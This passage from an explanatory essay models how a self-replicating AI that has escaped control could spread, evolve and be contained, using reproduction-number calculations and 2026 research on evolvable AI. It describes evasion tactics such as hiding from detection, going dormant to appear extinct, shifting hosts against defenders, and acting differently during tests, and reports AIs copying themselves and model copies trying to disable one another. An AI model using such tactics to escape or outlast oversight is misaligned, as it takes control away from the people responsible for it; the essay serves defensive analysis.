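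*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection can change agents that know nothing about it. Twenty agents were given arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and each new agent's instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for each token of output, the population came to write about half as much and its accuracy fell to 10%, although the individual agents learned nothing.

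Agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, so selecting for shorter writing increased mistakes even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Something similar could happen to an uncontrolled AI if defenders mostly caught the units that used the most computing. The survivors would be harder to find, but they might also be worse at breaking into new hosts, so R might not rise at all.

The researchers in the experiment set the rules for what got copied. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Richards (2026) started with random 32-byte programs and let copying emerge by itself. When programs were penalized for running, they were more likely to evolve to stop early during a test of their abilities while still copying themselves when they met other programs. These programs are far too simple to plan, so behavior can differ between a test and other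 settings without any intention to deceive.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up these concerns in an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their definition of evolvable AI, quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection happens in an open environment and human control erodes.

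Their most important claim for a model of spread is that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help an AI escape that control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to bacteria and pests becoming resistant to the chemicals people use against them. According to the National Academies, penicillin easily cured most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections in the mid-1940s, but bacteria have since evolved defenses against all but the newest antibiotics.

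A calculation shows how this could work with AI. Suppose 10,000 units are running and ten of them are unusually well hidden, but replicate more slowly as a result:

| | Ordinary units | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Replication rate per day | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Removal rate before defenders improve detection | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Removal rate afterwards | 0.375 | 0.10 |
| R afterwards | 0.67 | 1.5 |

Before the improvement, ordinary units multiply faster than hidden ones, so hidden units make up a shrinking share of the population. Afterwards the population falls by almost 99% in 45 days, to about 130 units. Most of the remaining units are hidden, and the number of hidden units grows to about 1,500 by day 100, so the earlier fall would be a misleading sign of success.

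However, this outcome depends on the hidden units having an R above 1 after detection improves. If hiding had slowed their replication to 0.08 a day, their R would have been 0.8 and both kinds would have died out. Control therefore has to bring R below 1 for every variant that arises, and do so before new variants appear, but it doesn't have to be perfect. The smallpox campaign, for example, eradicated the disease without vaccinating everyone.

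In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry mainly disputes that such evolution is close. AI companies and their customers choose which systems to copy, so he compares today's AIs to domesticated animals. He considers this process breeding rather than blind selection, even when many people with different aims make the choices. He also points out that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

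The two sides mostly agree, though, about an AI that is already outside human control. *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry's earlier paper with Simon Friederich, accepts that AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry thinks attempts to remove them would select for AIs that evade removal. He expects a long arms race in which neither the AIs nor the people fighting them win permanently. His main precedent is malware, which he calls a decades-long natural experiment in self-spreading software. Malware has done a lot of damage without taking over the internet.

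That precedent is good evidence that defenders adapt, but weaker evidence about how fast an AI would, because people had to write most new versions of malware and could lose interest, as Conficker's makers did. An AI that can find its own way into each machine doesn't have to wait for people to write a new version.

In July, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argued that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. It cited experiments, including Palisade's, in which AIs copied themselves, but granted that this ability had not evolved. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answered that excessive caution has downsides too, and that success at copying does not shape the next generation of current AIs. Boudry expects selfish drives to take up to millions of rounds of selection to develop.

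How much warning defenders get depends on what has to evolve. The Toronto worm went through about five generations a week, and at that rate a thousand generations would take nearly four years. If an AI needed that many to become dangerous, defenders would have plenty of time to notice. But raising R from 0.8 to 1.1 might take only one useful change, which would help an AI spread even if it had no drive for self-preservation.

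Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the PNAS paper gives regulators no way to tell when a system has become evolvable. They propose assessing whether an AI can start new instances, pass on changes, vary and reach outside systems, and whether it faces selection. They also want developers to record how each agent's instructions, memory and tools descend from earlier ones. These records could help replace the assumed 1% with a measurement, at least for agents still under control.

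### How planning differs from mutation

A pathogen does not choose hosts, wait for a better moment, tell other pathogens what worked or rewrite itself. An AI might do all four, and each would break a different assumption of the models:

| What the AI does | Assumption that fails | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its hosts | Contacts are random | R measured on random targets is too low |
| Waits | Rates stay constant | A quiet population looks harmless or extinct |
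| Shares discoveries | Units succeed or fail independently | R rises for every unit at once |
| Rewrites itself | Each generation has the same chances | R for the first generation doesn't apply to later ones |

An AI that waits is especially awkward for defenders. Suppose 20 units stop replicating for 30 days, and inactivity lowers their removal rate to 2% a day. Defenders watching for the whole month would see no new units and estimate an R of zero. But about 11 units would still be running at the end, and they could start replicating again after somebody published a software flaw they could exploit.

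Sharing discoveries makes adaptation much faster. If one unit in a million has a trait that lets it multiply 10% faster per generation than the rest, blind selection needs about 145 generations to spread that trait to half the population, or more than six months at the Toronto worm's pace. In the run with the leaked passwords, one agent told the others what it had found.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three forms of adaptation mathematically. In the Darwinian model, behavior never changes within a lineage, so a population adapts only as better-suited lineages outgrow the others. This can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. In the Lamarckian model, individuals learn and pass on what they learned, so adaptation no longer depends on rare lineages. In the third model, agents also generate several versions of themselves, test them and keep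 the best. If learning works well enough, the third kind of adaptation is the fastest and the Darwinian kind is the slowest. Trying more versions always helps in this model, but the benefit levels off on hard problems.

Trying many versions quickly helps the agents only if they test for the right thing. Otherwise, they reach the wrong behavior faster. For example, an AI that misjudged how defenders find it could put a lot of effort into hiding the wrong traces. Defenders might encourage such mistakes with decoys, although a capable AI could learn to recognize them.

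Redesign can also make an AI worse at reproducing. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) replaces random mutation with AIs that design their successors, and proves that their success at reproducing need not increase and can fall to zero. If success has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants identical to itself, the population does approach the best level it can reach. An uncontrolled AI could meet the second condition by keeping an unmodified copy of itself. But the theorem doesn't cover the situation defenders would worry about most, because Harris assumes that people decide which systems get computing power, and leaves out communication between AIs and any reaction to human behavior.

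Successful adaptation doesn't always raise R either. *Evolution of pathogens towards low R0 in heterogeneous populations* (Kao, 2006) models pathogens that exploit hosts with many contacts. This raises R but uses up nearby hosts sooner, and the pathogen can evolve toward a lower R, even to extinction. An AI that concentrated on a company's best-connected servers might likewise run short of nearby servers, unless it foresaw the problem.

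Units that plan may also work against each other. SecurityWeek reports on an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one model worked on conflicting tasks without being told about the others. Within four hours, every copy had concluded that the others were deliberately blocking it and had tried to disable or outlast them. Such conflict would raise the removal rate without any action by defenders. The experiment also shows how quickly an agent can respond to a perceived opponent.

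### Weaknesses that copies share

Because copies of an AI share weights, they fail at the same tasks and may also leave similar traces. Suppose a new detection rule has a 90% chance of working on any given unit. If the rule succeeded or failed independently on each of 1,000 units, about 100 would survive. If all the units left the same traces, the rule would have a 90% chance of finding all of them and a 10% chance of finding none. An average of 100 units survive in both cases, but defenders have a realistic chance of ending the outbreak with one measure only if the units leave the same traces.

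Selection can increase this uniformity. In the market that charged for tokens, the descendants of one founding agent made up 93% of the final population on average. A fast-growing AI population may become uniform in the same way, with most of its units descending from whichever early one did best.

How much this helps depends on what the copies share and whether defenders can detect it. A rule that recognizes one exact weights file stops working if the AI compresses the file differently, even though the model behaves almost the same. Dependence on one hosted model or payment company is harder to disguise, but the company still has to tell the copies apart from ordinary customers.

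An AI could protect itself by using several different models, but the second-best model for replication has a lower R than the best one, and copies using different models might have more trouble sharing tools. If the weaker models' R is below 1, they add no lasting protection.

### Defenders who react, and an R that changes

Defenders usually do more as an outbreak gets worse, as computer owners did when Code Red returned. A model can represent this with an R that changes over time, defined as the average number of new units one unit would set up if current conditions continued. With the rates used here, R equals new units per day divided by removals per day. If 30 units started last week and 20 stopped, R was about 1.5. Defenders can estimate R this way without knowing the total number of units, but the estimate will be wrong if they miss a larger share of starts than of stops, or the reverse.

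Suppose an AI begins with λ = 0.25 and μ = 0.125, and defenders triple the removal rate after 30 days. R falls from 2 to 0.67. The expected population peaks at about 43 and falls back to one by day 60. If the rates stay at their new values, the AI is certain to die out eventually. It does so despite a month with R above 1 because premise 4 failed.

Kendall's 1948 model also covers the reverse case. Suppose an AI has λ = 0.16 and μ = 0.2, so that R is 0.8, and a newly published flaw then raises λ to 0.4 and R to 2. If this happens on day 20, a line from one founder has an 11% chance of lasting. If it happens on day 60, the chance is under 2%, because more lines have died out by then. The longer R stays below 1, the lower the risk from a later change.

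If defenders respond to outdated counts, the number of units can rise and fall in waves. Suppose R is 2 when there are few units, and defenders' efforts reduce it to 2/(1 + N/100), where N is the number of units they know about. If N is up to date, the population levels off at 100. If N is three generations old, a population that starts at ten climbs to about 370, falls to 13 and then grows again, because defenders relax as the count drops. Had they kept up their strongest effort as the count fell, R would have stayed at 0.42 and the outbreak would probably have ended within several generations.

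### When both sides plan

An R that changes over time works well when the changes have causes outside the AI, such as a new patch or a shortage of hosts, but it poorly predicts how a new defense will affect an AI that responds to it. OpenAI's agents, for instance, soon found a way around the repairs to the company's package store.

Game theory handles this better, because it treats each side's best choice as depending on the other's. Suppose an AI can put new units on cloud servers or home devices, and defenders have enough staff to watch only one of the two closely:

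| | R on cloud servers | R on home devices |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders watch cloud servers | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Defenders watch home devices | 2.0 | 0.7 |

If the AI starts on cloud servers and defenders begin watching them, they will correctly measure an R of 0.6 and expect extinction, but the AI can move to home devices and grow again. If R changes in proportion to effort, the defenders' best plan is to spend 65% of their effort on cloud servers and 35% on home devices, which gives an R of 1.09 in both places. Because even the best split leaves R above 1, they would need about a fifth more staff to bring it below 1 everywhere.

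Modeling such a game requires knowing the AI's goals and what it can observe, and defenders may know neither. The simpler models are probably good enough for an AI that is slow to notice defenses or can't change tactics. The small AI models that fit on household devices may be like this for now, since they struggle to carry out even a fixed sequence of steps.

An AI that adapts still dies out if R stays below 1 for every variant it produces and every tactic it can use, not just the ones defenders have measured. Some limits help against all of these at once. A cap on the number of attempts still restricts an AI that plans, though the cap has to be much lower. A model also cannot run on hardware with too little memory, however clever it is.

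The prediction of wide spread is less certain, because defenders can also change the rates. But they have to do so before the AI reaches places they can't monitor, and their initial estimate of R may be out of date by the time they act.
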